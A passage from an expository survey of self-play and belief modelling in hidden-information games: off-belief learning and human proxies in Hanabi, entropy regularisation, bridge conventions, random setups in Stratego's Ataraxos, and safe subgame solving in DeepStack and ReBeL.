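Hanabi is too large to solve by working backwards from every ending, so Hu and colleagues use a belief network trained on games played by π₀. Each time the learning agent acts, the program samples a guess at the agent's own hand from this network. It applies the action to that imagined deal, lets the partner reply with π₁, and scores the action by the result. Even if the partner hinted white because the second card was playable, the imagined hand reflects only which cards are white, so the agent gets no reward for reading anything more into the hint.

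### What each level adds

The random base policy gives what Hu and colleagues call level 1. Level 2 repeats the procedure with level 1 as the base, so the agent interprets its partner's moves as if the partner shares useful facts and avoids pointless actions. For instance, if the partner passes up a play that looks good, the agent infers that the partner can see a reason against it. Level 3 uses level 2 as its base, and so on.

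Hu and colleagues tested the agents with three unfamiliar partners. One, trained with Other-Play, used rank hints to tell its partner to play a card. Another used colour hints, and the third imitated human games from a website.

| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Rank-hint agent | Colour-hint agent | Imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
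| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agent averages a surprisingly good score of almost 21 points without any conventions. It has enough information to identify both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays, and most of the others are safe to play whatever their colour.

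The level-1 agent's beliefs are still false about every partner it meets, including its own copy, because none of them acts at random. Its copy chooses hints carefully, so a card the copy points out is probably more useful than a random one, but the agent ignores this. As a result, it scores about three points a game less than the Other-Play agent does in self-play. However, ignoring true information mostly makes the agent slow, whereas SAD agents act confidently on information their partners never conveyed. All level-1 agents make the same error, so each can plan around it in the others.

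A poker opponent could exploit an agent that treated every bet as random, but a Hanabi partner has no reason to take advantage.

Agents at the higher levels recover nearly all the lost points, but they regain the inferences in a fixed order set by the level below, regardless of the partner. From level 2 to level 4, the average score rises from 18.74 to 21.78 with the colour-hint agent but falls from 15.99 to 14.46 with the rank-hint agent. The fall is only a little larger than chance variation would explain. Still, it looks as if successive levels move towards conventions that suit one partner better than the other, and an agent can't switch conventions after meeting a partner they don't suit.

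The theory's guarantee of a single answer also holds only approximately in practice. In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to differ at higher levels because some situations came up rarely, and each level amplified the errors of the one before. Even in theory, the guarantee fails when players move at the same time, unless somebody imposes an order on the moves. Hu and colleagues point out that people adapt to each other and even introduce conventions during a game, which off-belief learning doesn't attempt.

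### Imitation partners in 2025

Tests with real people are slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built standard substitutes for human players. They trained networks to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They then improved these networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style. Other researchers can't download these human proxies, but they can test an agent by having it play 1,000 games with them.

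In the two-player game, the proxies average 22.76 points with each other. The level-4 off-belief agent, which had not learned from any human games, averaged 21.04 with them. The second-best agent averaged 19.41 and had trained with an imitation of human players, built from the small set of games that Dizdarević and colleagues made public. Other-Play averaged 13.91 and plain self-play 10.16.

The Other-Play agent's median score was 19, well above its mean, which suggests that its games mostly either went well or failed completely. A team that loses its third life scores zero here, so a few misread hints can reduce an otherwise good game to zero.

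Level 4 scored 16.76 with the earlier imitator and 21.04 with the proxies, but only the partners had changed, because Dizdarević and colleagues used the agent that Hu and colleagues had already trained. Pure imitators tend to blunder in unfamiliar positions, and self-play trained most of that out of the proxies. Part of the 4-point difference therefore presumably comes from more competent partners rather than better understanding.

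The players whose games were used to build the proxies also follow a shared, published collection of conventions, although they mix and adapt them. Someone who learned the game at home may hint quite differently. Dizdarević and colleagues found that the proxies resemble people in how often they give hints and how much they know about a card before playing it, but left having the proxies play with people to future work.

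The agents also differed in how well their policies predict the moves that people make. Plain self-play had an average loss of 12.60, which corresponds to giving the person's actual move a probability of about three in a million. Level 4 had a loss of 1.33, or about 26%. But the agent that came second with the proxies had a loss of 10.82, so an agent can evidently understand people's hints and work well with them without hinting or playing as they would.

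### More randomness in training

The latest improvement in cross-play comes from a much simpler method. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play but gave more weight to randomness in the agent's choices during training. Rudolph and colleagues found the usual default for this weight too low in games between opponents. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

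A game with three actions shows why this can help. Two players score 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they score 1. Self-play settles on the first or second action, so agents from different runs average zero when paired. But if training forces the partner to act almost at random, the first action earns an average of about (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3, while the third always earns 1. Agents in every run therefore learn to prefer the third action.

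An agent using a private code scores well with a partner who follows it precisely and badly with one who often does something else. Heavy randomness during training therefore favours hints that make sense on their own.

In the Hanabi results below, the higher weight is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. In cross-play, every player comes from a different training run.

| Players | Weight 0.01, own copies | Weight 0.01, other runs | Higher weight, own copies | Higher weight, other runs |
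|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher weight lowers the self-play score by 0.03 points and raises the cross-play score by 9. Forkel and colleagues also trained their own version of off-belief learning up to level 6, and it scored 24.30 with other runs. A single training run of it took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, compared with a little over 40 for their method. With four players, the low-weight agents play almost perfectly with copies of themselves but are useless with anyone else.

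Forkel and colleagues also proved that with enough weight on randomness, an idealised form of training leads to the same policy from any starting point. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and a separate set of probabilities for every situation, which no program could store for Hanabi. An earlier version also covered ordinary steps, but they found a mistake in that part and now offer that result only as a conjecture.

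The method can also fail. Suppose two players score 3 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. With a random partner, the first and second actions each average 1 and the third only 2/3. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either of the first two, and it averages 1.5 with a partner in the same position, when always choosing the third would give both players 2. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the barrier deducts 8 points, Alice ends the game instead, because a Bob who acts fairly randomly may name the wrong animal even after seeing it. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the agents acted so randomly that they hardly learned to play.

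The Hanabi scores all measure how well reruns of one program work together, and each condition had only four or five training runs. The self-play agent that people struggled with in 2020 also did well on that test. An agent that averages 24.45 with its reruns may have learned hints that anyone would understand, or it may have learned an odd style that this kind of training reliably produces. Pairing it with the human proxies would be an easy first test of which it learned.

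### Bridge, where opponents may ask what a bid means

Bridge has two partnerships, so each player has to interpret one partner and two opponents. The four players start with 13 cards each and see only their own. They then bid in an auction. Each bid names a number of tricks and a trump suit (or no trumps) and must be higher than the last, and the highest bid becomes the contract. Partners also use their bids to describe their cards.

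A Hanabi hint must include a true fact about the cards, but the rules of bridge let a player bid two diamonds with any hand. Many pairs open the auction with two diamonds to show a weak hand with six diamonds. Others use the same bid, known as the Multi, mostly for a weak hand with six hearts or six spades. If the bidder is using the Multi but the partner thinks the bid shows diamonds, a partner with three diamonds may pass, and the pair then has to play with diamonds as trumps when the bidder holds only one.

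Other-Play can't remove this kind of code by scrambling the suits, because they aren't interchangeable. Spades outrank hearts in the auction, and contracts in either suit score more per trick than contracts in diamonds or clubs. Off-belief learning would fit better. At level 1, an agent would ignore what its partner's bids suggest about the cards and bid towards a contract that suited its own hand. At level 2, it would presumably infer that a partner who bids spades holds spades, which is close to natural bidding. These predictions about off-belief learning are guesses based on how it works in Hanabi.

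Bridge also forbids secret codes. Partners may agree on almost any meaning for a bid, within limits set by the organisers, but their opponents are entitled to know the agreement. Two copies of a self-trained agent would have trouble complying, because the very precise code they share exists only as the numbers in a network, and nobody has a list of what the bids mean.

A developer could explain a network's bid by dealing 100,000 random hands, keeping those with which the network would make that bid at that point in the auction, and describing what they have in common. But a description short enough for a person to use leaves things out. "A weak hand with six spades" might be true of nine hands in ten, while the partner's network also accounts for the tenth and for the weak hands with which the bidder would have passed. The opponents would then have less accurate beliefs about the bidder's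 hand than the partner, even though everyone had answered honestly.

The same rule could correct the program's own false beliefs about strangers, because an opponent who explains a bid reveals a small part of their policy. A network whose only inputs are its cards and the sequence of bids can't use the explanation, so it will interpret a stranger's two diamonds as if a copy of itself had made the bid. A language model can at least take the explanation as text. When Dizdarević and colleagues added a description of the human conventions to the prompt of DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, its average score with the two-player Hanabi proxies rose from 5.43 to 9.91. With three players, it rose only from 14.38 to 14.62. Each average comes from only 100 games.

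## Does randomising the starting setup help?

Suppose an agent always hides its Flag in the back row during training, then meets someone who puts it in the front row. The agent has never seen this and may treat it as impossible. A simple remedy is to have the program arrange both armies at random at the start of every training game, so that any setup a stranger might use has some chance of appearing in training.

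The distribution of enemy armies in training becomes the agent's belief about its next opponent's hidden pieces. Even a uniform distribution builds in the assumption that opponents place their pieces at random, which people don't do.

### What random armies teach

A common way to protect the Flag is to enclose it in Bombs, of which each player has six. Ataraxos does this in about two-thirds of its setups, compared with about one in 500 uniformly random setups. A Flag in a back corner has only two neighbouring squares, but a random setup puts Bombs on both just 2% of the time (6/39 × 5/38). On most other squares, enclosing the Flag takes three or four Bombs.

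An agent trained on such armies would also misread what it discovers later. A person who finds Bombs on both squares next to a back corner would suspect that the corner holds the Flag. But in random setups, Bombs land near the Flag only by chance, so going by the setup alone, the corner piece is no more likely to be the Flag than any other piece that hasn't moved.

Random training doesn't cover every arrangement, since even a run as long as Ataraxos's could include at most 326 million armies. Suppose a human player habitually uses four setup features, each of which appears independently in one random army in 500. All four would appear together in one random army in 62.5 billion, so the agent would almost certainly never meet such an army in training.

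Random setups also change the game that the agent learns to play. In a small hiding game, a hider puts a Flag on one of four squares, one at the front and three at the back, and a seeker attacks one square. If the seeker picks the right square, the attack always succeeds at the front but only half the time at the back. When the Flag's position is uniformly random, attacking the front square captures it with probability 1/4, and attacking a back square with probability 1/8. The seeker therefore learns to attack the front every time.

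| Chance of capturing the Flag | Random square | Always at the front | Always at the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker always attacks the front | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Seeker plays the equilibrium | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

At equilibrium, the seeker attacks the front with probability 1/7 and each back square with probability 2/7. The hider places the Flag with the same probabilities, so its placement is random but not uniform. The seeker trained on randomly placed Flags has a good policy for a game in which chance places the Flag, but it has no minimax guarantee in the real game, where a hider who prefers the back beats it every time.

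### The experiment with Ataraxos

When Sokota and colleagues replaced Ataraxos's learned setups with uniformly random ones, it improved more slowly than in a matching run with learned setups. They attributed this to both weak armies and "bad assumptions" about the enemy's pieces. The evidence is thin because there was only one run of each kind, and neither used the full version's distributed training on 16 processors. Even the run with learned setups ended up substantially weaker than the full program. Sokota and colleagues also kept the learning rates and other settings chosen for the final design. They acknowledge that their trials show the effect of changing one part of this design, and that a version built around random setups might do better with its own settings.

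In their main training curve, they rated the program by its results against a fixed reference opponent. If they did the same here, the flatter curve covers only games against that one opponent, which presumably arranges its pieces sensibly. We can't tell from it how the program would have done against a person with strange setups, where random training might help most.

Without a setup network, the program presumably also had to play its test games with randomly arranged armies, and even a good player will lose many games with a badly arranged army, whatever it believes about the enemy. A first step towards separating the effect of bad setups from the effect of its beliefs would be to give the trained move network learned setups in the test games and measure how much of the lost strength returns.

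Even then, the network would have had little training with a sensible army. A better experiment would train it on games in which its own army comes from the setup network and only the enemy's is random. Any remaining weakness would come mostly from what it had learned about enemies. However, opponents with random armies are easier to beat, so the network would learn less from playing them.

### Learning setups without settling on one

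Ataraxos instead learns its setups from the results of its games. As the setup network places each piece, it predicts the result, and if the game turns out better than predicted, training makes those placements more likely. With the bonus for variety that Sokota and colleagues added, the network maximises

average result + α × entropy of the setups

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The entropy is the average of −ln P(setup), which is zero if the network always picks the same setup and about 76 if it picks uniformly among all of them. The weight α falls during training according to

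α = 0.1 / t^0.3

where t is the number of the training round. This roughly halves α each time t grows tenfold, so the bonus drops quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The full run lasted about 42,000 rounds.

If the average result of each setup stayed fixed, the best policy would choose each setup with probability proportional to exp(result/α). The last column of the table uses this formula to compare two setups, one of which wins 5 percentage points more often and loses 5 points less often than the other.

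| Round t | α | Bonus for uniformly random setups | How many times likelier the better setup is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 1.9 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 0.0063 | 0.48 | 7.6 million |
| 42,000 | 0.0041 | 0.31 | 39 billion |

In the first round, the bonus for random setups is 7.6, while the difference between winning every game and losing every game is only 2, so variety counts for more than winning. By the end, the largest possible bonus is 0.31, and the choice of setup depends mainly on how well it wins. The real probabilities are less extreme than the last column suggests, because a setup that the network uses too often becomes predictable and stops winning.

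If α fell too slowly, the program would spend much of its training on armies it had good reason to abandon, and the move network would keep learning about them, as in the uniform run. Sokota and colleagues found that this kind of excessive caution left the program's play underdeveloped.

If α fell too fast, the setup network would converge on setups that happened to beat a move network that was still weak. In the hiding game, a hider might similarly settle on the left back square after a few early wins. The seeker learns to attack that square, the hider jumps to another, and the seeker follows. Neither gathers much evidence about the squares they aren't currently using. Sokota and colleagues compare the variety in the program's play to a reserve of energy, and using it up too early causes the collapse in learning described earlier.

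Ataraxos randomly flips half its setups left to right, which doesn't weaken its play. The rules are the same for left and right, so the mirror image is exactly as strong as the original, and opponents can't learn which side the Flag is more likely to be on. (Other-Play uses the same idea when it scrambles the colours in Hanabi.) The flip prevents a one-sided habit from arising by accident, but it doesn't make the program right about a stranger who always hides the Flag on the left.

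The piece probabilities that the move network receives also assume random setups and moves, but this seems harmless because they are only an input. The network trains on sensible armies, so it can learn when to correct them, for instance that the Flag is more likely to be in a back corner than the 1/40 it receives. In the uniform-setup run, 1/40 was correct at the start of every game, so there was no such correction to learn.

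### Random positions that the agent can see

Randomising the starting position creates no false belief about that position if the agent can see it. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play with a single partner but changed the layout from game to game. They found that this kind of variety can even help an agent work with strangers.

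In the simplest test, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and have to reach different green squares. On a fixed layout, self-play can settle on a private rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. When the starting points and green squares move in every game, such a rule soon stops working. Agents trained on these changing layouts were then paired with partners from other training runs on the original layout, which training had left out. They averaged 0.931, where perfect coordination scores 0.955.

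The same approach worked in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. They compared their agents with others trained in only one kitchen, using methods designed to prepare them for unfamiliar partners. In 100 new kitchens, the single-kitchen agents scored nothing. They had apparently learned routines tied to particular squares, such as walking to the third square from the left.

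Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with agents in two of the standard kitchens. People scored more with agents trained across many kitchens than with agents that had practised in the test kitchen with varied partners. They scored even more with E3T, the best single-kitchen method, but rated the many-kitchen agents as better partners. The many-kitchen agents bumped into people less often, which suggests they had learned a general habit of keeping out of the way.

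In the grid game, each agent can see everything except what the other intends to do, so the agents learned nothing false about hidden facts from the random layouts. Randomising made conventions that depend on one layout useless, though a general convention for sharing a grid could still survive. This is good evidence for varying what players can see, but it gives little reason to expect the same benefit from varying a hidden army.

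Competitive Pokémon has a little more hidden information. Each player brings a team of six creatures and picks four for the battle. Opponents see all six but not their exact strengths, and two of the four picked stay hidden at first. There are roughly 10¹³⁹ possible teams, so most opponents bring a new team.

In an early version of *VGC-Bench* (2025), researchers trained agents on 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams, then had the best agent from each group play 100 games against each of the others. The one-team agent got these results:

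| Games won by the one-team agent, out of 100 | Against 3-team agent | Against 10-team agent | Against 30-team agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the team they had all trained on | 79 | 83 | 92 |
| With four teams that none had trained on | 55 | 34 | 33 |

Training on more teams made the agents worse with the familiar team but better, on the whole, with unfamiliar ones. But the 3-team agent did no better than the 1-team agent with new teams, and the 30-team agent lost 55 of 100 games to the 10-team agent, a margin that could easily be luck. The agents also differed in the method used to produce them, because the best method varied from group to group.

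Training with a variety of teams didn't make the agents hard to exploit either. In the same version, the researchers trained an opponent to exploit each of the four agents, and it won about 100% of its games against every one. The abstract of a later version reports that the method that does best with one team becomes more exploitable as the number of teams grows. Because so much of a Pokémon team is visible, the better results with new teams may have little to do with beliefs about what is hidden. An agent trained with 30 teams has probably learned more about how to use its own creatures and respond to the ones it sees.

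### Random hands in poker

A poker program can take the probabilities of its opponent's hidden cards as an input. Training it on random probabilities has a quite different effect from training on random armies.

In the betting example, let q be the probability that the bettor's hand is weak when the caller has to decide. A call is worth 3q − 1 on average. Suppose we train a network to predict this value on situations where q is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, without giving it q as an input. Its best prediction is the average, 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5, so an agent that relies on it calls every time. Against the stranger who bluffs with one weak hand in ten, q is 1/11, and each call loses 8/11 on average.

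If the network receives q as an input, it can learn the whole line 3q − 1, giving −8/11 when q is 1/11, zero when q is 1/3, and 0.5 when q is 1/2. Both networks train on the same situations, drawn from the same uniform distribution. The network that receives q uses that distribution only for practice, without absorbing it as a belief about opponents as the other network does. A Stratego agent trained on random enemy armies is like the network that doesn't receive q.

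*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em that calculates its policy during play. The program looks a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate what each hand would be worth from there. The network receives the pot size, the cards on the table and both players' ranges. A range lists the probability of each hand a player might hold.

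DeepStack finds its policy by adjusting both players' play over about a thousand rounds of calculation. The ranges change in each round, and the network has to handle many that would never occur between good players. Moravčík and colleagues therefore wanted their training ranges to cover whatever might come up in the calculation, as well as those in a good solution.

They generated each range by repeatedly dividing the hands in two:

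1. Sort the possible hands by strength and split them into a weaker and a stronger half.
2. Divide the total probability between the halves at a random point.
3. Do the same within each half, until every hand has its own probability.

With four hands, the first division might give 30% to the weaker two and 70% to the stronger two. The next might split the 30% into 10% and 20%, and the 70% into 65% and 5%. Giving every hand an independent random weight would be simpler, but with more than a thousand hands the weights would average out. The stronger half would nearly always get between 47% and 53% of the probability, and the network would hardly ever train on situations where a player was likely to have a strong hand. The method of drawing random ranges therefore determines what the network learns from.

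The researchers generated and solved 10 million random situations for the round after the fourth shared card (the turn) and 1 million for the round after the third (the flop). The turn situations alone took more than 175 years of processor time. The extra data seems to have helped. The turn network's average error rose from 0.016 of the pot on the situations it had trained on to 0.026 on new ones, while the flop network's rose from 0.008 to 0.034.

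DeepStack won an average of 0.49 big blinds a hand from 33 professional players over 44,852 hands. Local best response, which had won more than 3 big blinds a hand from earlier programs, lost at least 0.35 a hand to DeepStack. These results reflect the whole design, so we can't tell how much the random ranges contributed, but the network was evidently accurate enough to be useful.

Brown and colleagues thought the method was wasteful because most random ranges have nothing to do with real play. They compared it to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. They also pointed out that DeepStack needed expert knowledge of poker to make the method work, for instance to group similar hands. Their own poker program, ReBeL, also takes beliefs as an input, but it learns from the beliefs that arise when it searches and plays against itself. ReBeL beat a top professional, so random ranges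 are not essential. But it may get less practice with ranges that its own games rarely produce.

DeepStack's approach is much harder to apply to Stratego. DeepStack sorts poker hands into 1,000 groups and gives its network one probability for each. No network could take a separate probability for each of 10³³ armies. A summary giving the chance of each piece type on each square would be small enough, and Ataraxos already receives inputs of that form. But those inputs are always calculated for a random opponent. If someone replaced them with probabilities from human games, the network would probably use them incorrectly, since it was trained only on probabilities calculated for a random opponent.

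Copying DeepStack more closely would require training the network on many different distributions of enemy armies and giving it the current distribution as an input. A square-by-square summary of that distribution would still leave out relationships between the pieces' positions, such as the tendency of Bombs to surround the Flag.

### Coverage and correct probabilities

One compromise for Stratego would be to mix some random enemy armies into ordinary self-play, though Sokota and colleagues don't report trying this. If an agent never puts its own Flag in the front row, and a tenth of its training games use a random enemy army, it would meet a front-row Flag in 2.5% of its games, because a quarter of random armies have the Flag there.

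Now it faces a stranger who puts the Flag there half the time. The correct odds are 1 to 1, but the agent starts with odds of 1 to 39. Its belief is still badly wrong, but strong evidence can correct it, which would be impossible if the odds had started at zero. The random games have also given the agent coverage, meaning some practice in the situations that a stranger might create, including armies like this one, but not the correct probabilities, which depend on the stranger. Doubling the share of random armies would make the agent's belief about this opponent more accurate, but its belief about everyone who keeps the Flag at the back less accurate.

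Sometimes a randomised starting setup helps as long as it covers every possibility, even if the probabilities are unrealistic. When DeepStack recalculates its policy in the middle of a hand, the calculation deals the opponent a hypothetical new hand. The opponent can then take a fixed payment, set at what that hand was already worth, or play on. If the new policy allowed some hand to earn more than its payment, the opponent would play on with that hand, and the calculation would adjust until the gain disappeared. The hypothetical deal doesn't have to match the cards the real opponent is likely to hold, but it must give every hand some chance, because a hand with zero probability can't change the policy.

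Moravčík and colleagues used this freedom to save time. In some situations, DeepStack deals the imagined hands from a mixture that is 90% its own estimate of the opponent's range and 10% uniform. This reduces the rounds of calculation needed when the estimate is good, and the theoretical guarantee holds even when it is bad. They also describe a more aggressive version, in which 90% of the time the imagined opponent receives a hand from the estimated range and must play on. This can be even faster, but the guarantee is lost if the estimate is wrong.

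## What goes wrong when a program searches from its self-play belief?

Many programs don't simply play the action that their trained network prefers. They search first, which means using extra computation during the game to simulate how it might continue. A chess program can start from the position on the board. A program that faces hidden information has to guess the position, so a simple search goes like this:

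1. Draw many guesses at the hidden cards or pieces from the program's belief.
2. For each guess and each legal action, play the game forward, with the trained policy choosing for both sides.
3. Average the results for each action.
4. Choose the action with the highest average.

If the program learned by self-play, the search treats the opponent as a copy of the program throughout. The guesses reflect what a copy would be hiding, and the simulated opponent replies as a copy would. Most programs also stop each simulation early and use a network's forecast of how a game between copies would end.

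Suppose a Stratego program can attack a hidden piece in a back corner that must be either the Flag or a Bomb. Capturing the Flag is worth 1, and losing a strong piece to a Bomb leaves a position worth −0.5. If copies of the program have the Flag there 60% of the time, the attack averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it looks much better than a quiet move worth 0.1. Against a stranger who uses the corner as a decoy and has the Flag there only 10% of the time, the attack averages −0.35. Running more simulations only makes the 0.4 estimate more precise, and it is still wrong for this stranger.

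### When searching is worse than not searching

Choosing the action with the highest average payoff can also go wrong when the belief is correct, as it did for the caller who trusted a belief of 1/3 and called every time. Brown and colleagues give a similar example from the version of rock-paper-scissors in which Scissors doubles the stakes. If player 2 calculates that player 1 chooses Rock slightly more than 40% of the time, playing Paper every time is a best response. An opponent who knows player 2 reasons this way can play Scissors every time and win 2 points a round.

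The simulated replies cause a similar problem. Suppose a program is in the bettor's seat of the betting game, and its own caller side calls 45% of bets instead of 50%. A simulated bluff then has a 55% chance of winning 1 and a 45% chance of losing 1, which averages 0.10, so the search recommends bluffing with every weak hand. This gains 0.025 a hand in simulation. Against a stranger who always calls, the program wins 0.50 a hand, while its trained policy of bluffing with half its weak hands would have won 0.75.

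### A coin toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game to show how a search can avoid depending on a belief about the opponent. A coin lands Heads or Tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin or play on, in which case player 2 guesses how it landed. Selling earns player 1 $0.50 if the coin landed Heads and loses $0.50 if it landed Tails. Player 2 wins $1 from player 1 for a right guess and loses $1 for a wrong one. Player 2 can also forfeit $1 instead of guessing, which is never a good idea.

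Player 2's best policy is to guess Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75% of the time. For either result of the coin toss, Player 1 then earns the same whether it plays on or sells, and its average payoff is zero.

Suppose player 2 instead has a mediocre policy from training, which guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. In the training games, player 1 played on with three-quarters of Heads coins and half of Tails coins. When player 1 plays on, player 2's belief that the coin shows Heads is therefore

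(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5

A program that searches from this belief always guesses Heads. Player 1 can then sell every Heads coin for $0.50 and play on with every Tails coin to earn $1, for an average of $0.75. Player 1 could have averaged only $0.50 against the policy from training.

Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving, where a subgame is roughly the part of the game that remains after a given series of public actions. The method assumes that the opponent reached the subgame by following the expected policy, and therefore that the belief of 3/5 is correct.

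The safe method ignores that figure. Like DeepStack's recalculation in poker, it deals player 1 a new imaginary coin, with Heads and Tails equally likely, and offers a choice between a fixed payment and playing on. The payment is nothing with Heads and $0.50 with Tails, which is what playing on with that coin could earn against player 2's trained policy. Player 2 then looks for a policy that never lets player 1 earn more than the payment by playing on. If player 2 guesses Heads with probability p and never forfeits, playing on earns 1 − 2p dollars with Heads and 2p − 1 dollars with Tails, so p must lie between 1/2 and 3/4. Player 2 can't always guess Heads, because player 1 would then earn $1 by playing on with Tails.

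| Player 2's policy | The most player 1 can average |
|---|---|
| Trained policy, without search | $0.50 |
| Unsafe search: always guess Heads | $0.75 |
| Safe search, p = 3/4 | $0.50 |
| Safe search, p = 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Equilibrium, p = 1/4 | $0 |

The safe method never does worse than the trained policy, but here it rules out the equilibrium. The payment for Heads is zero, but p = 1/4 would let player 1 earn $0.50 by playing on with Heads. This restriction is unnecessary because player 1 could already get $0.50 by selling the coin, so player 2 can safely raise the payment for Heads to $0.50. Brown and Sandholm's improved method raises payments in this way, but avoids applying the same increase in full in several subgames.

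Safe solving can also handle an action that never occurs in self-play, such as the tiny bet of 0.1, for which Bayes' rule gives 0/0. At equilibrium a strong hand earns 1.5 and a weak hand earns nothing, so these are the payments. If the caller calls tiny bets with probability c, a weak hand that makes one earns 1 − 1.1c, which is no more than its payment of zero when c is at least 10/11. A strong hand can't earn more than 1.1 from a tiny bet, which is below its payment. So the caller should call at least ten times in eleven, whichever hands this stranger makes tiny bets with.

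### How often unsafe search fails in poker

Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on simplified poker games small enough for them to calculate exploitability. They first computed a rough policy in advance by lumping similar hands into groups, then searched for a better one after the first shared cards or, in one game, after the fourth. These are the results for the larger of two games that end after the first three shared cards, in big blinds a hand:

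| Groups of hands in the rough policy | No search | Unsafe search | Basic safe search | Best safe variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.284 | 0.066 | 0.180 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 | 0.165 | 0.038 | 0.102 | 0.037 |
| 30,000 | 0.041 | 0.397 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

Unsafe search lowered exploitability in eight of the nine tests across three games, and did better than basic safe search in the same eight. In the ninth, it made a fairly good policy almost ten times as exploitable. When developers can't calculate exploitability, as in full-scale poker, they have no easy way to know which result to expect.

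The best variant gives up the strict guarantee and sets the payments by estimating what each hand would be worth if both players played well. This works because a value can be easier to estimate than a policy. In one test, a simplified game 0.02% the size of the full game produced a first-player policy that an opponent could beat by 0.112 big blinds a hand. But the same simplified game gave an estimate of 0.035 for the second player's expected winnings under good play, close to the true 0.037.

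### DeepStack and ReBeL

DeepStack uses safe solving before each action. Between actions, it keeps its own range and a value for each hand the opponent might hold. It can update its range exactly because it knows its own policy, and the opponent's values set the payment. It therefore doesn't have to interpret a stranger's bet to keep its theoretical guarantee.

ReBeL starts with the game with the referee, in which everyone knows how likely each player is to hold each hand. Brown and colleagues call these probabilities, together with what both players can see, a public belief state. ReBeL searches from this state by repeatedly adjusting both players' policies, and a network estimates the value of each hand where the search stops. ReBeL can calculate these probabilities exactly in self-play, but not against a stranger.

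ReBeL handles this by picking one round of its calculation at random and continuing as if both players had used the policies from that round. In the doubled rock-paper-scissors game, player 2's policy in one round might be to play Rock every time. That does no harm if the program picks such a round 40% of the time and the other rounds make up the rest of the equilibrium. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an accurate enough network, this keeps ReBeL's average play close to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, even when the opponent's policy is unknown. The minimax guarantee therefore holds approximately even if ReBeL's belief about the stranger is false.

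ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 0.165 big blinds a hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069. A restricted version of local best response lost to ReBeL by 0.88 big blinds a hand. Brown and colleagues also say that earlier safe search methods weakened play in practice, and that every previous program that searched in games with hidden information, including DeepStack, therefore used unsafe search at least in part.

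### Why the cost grows with hidden information

These methods need a number for every hand each player might hold, including hands the searching player knows are impossible. A caller with a Queen knows it isn't holding a King. But the bettor doesn't know this, and whether a bluff makes sense depends on how the caller would respond with a King, so the calculation has to include the King too.

ReBeL's networks take as input a probability for each hand that each player might hold. In two-player Texas Hold'em, that makes 2,652 probabilities, which a network can handle, but Stratego has far too many possible arrangements of hidden pieces. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the input grows in proportion to the number of possible hands, which makes the method unworkable in games with far more hidden information than poker.

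### How Ataraxos searches

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, avoids the long list by sampling, like the simple search above, but it doesn't just pick the move with the highest average. It divides 1,000 simulations among the legal moves. With 20 legal moves, for example, it draws about 50 guesses at the enemy army and tries every move against each guess. Each simulation ends with the move network's forecast of the result, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

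Let q(a) be the average forecast for move a, π(a) the probability that the move network gives it, and ρ(a) its probability if the program chose a movable piece at random and then a random move for that piece. The search looks for new probabilities, s, that maximise

(average of q under s) − α × D(s, ρ) − β × D(s, π)

where D(s, π), the sum over all moves of s(a) × ln(s(a)/π(a)), measures how far s has moved from π. The answer is

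s(a) ∝ [exp(q(a)) × ρ(a)^α × π(a)^β]^(1/(α + β))

with α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. The program then draws its move from s. Since 1/(α + β) is about 45, raising a move's average by 0.05 makes it roughly ten times as likely relative to the others. The term with β is the penalty for leaving the move network's policy.

For example, suppose there are two legal moves, which random play would choose equally often. The move network gives A 90% and B 10%, and the search estimates that B is better by the amount in the left-hand column:

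| Estimated advantage of B | Probability of B | Probability of B if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 57% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.10 | 93% | Nearly 100% |

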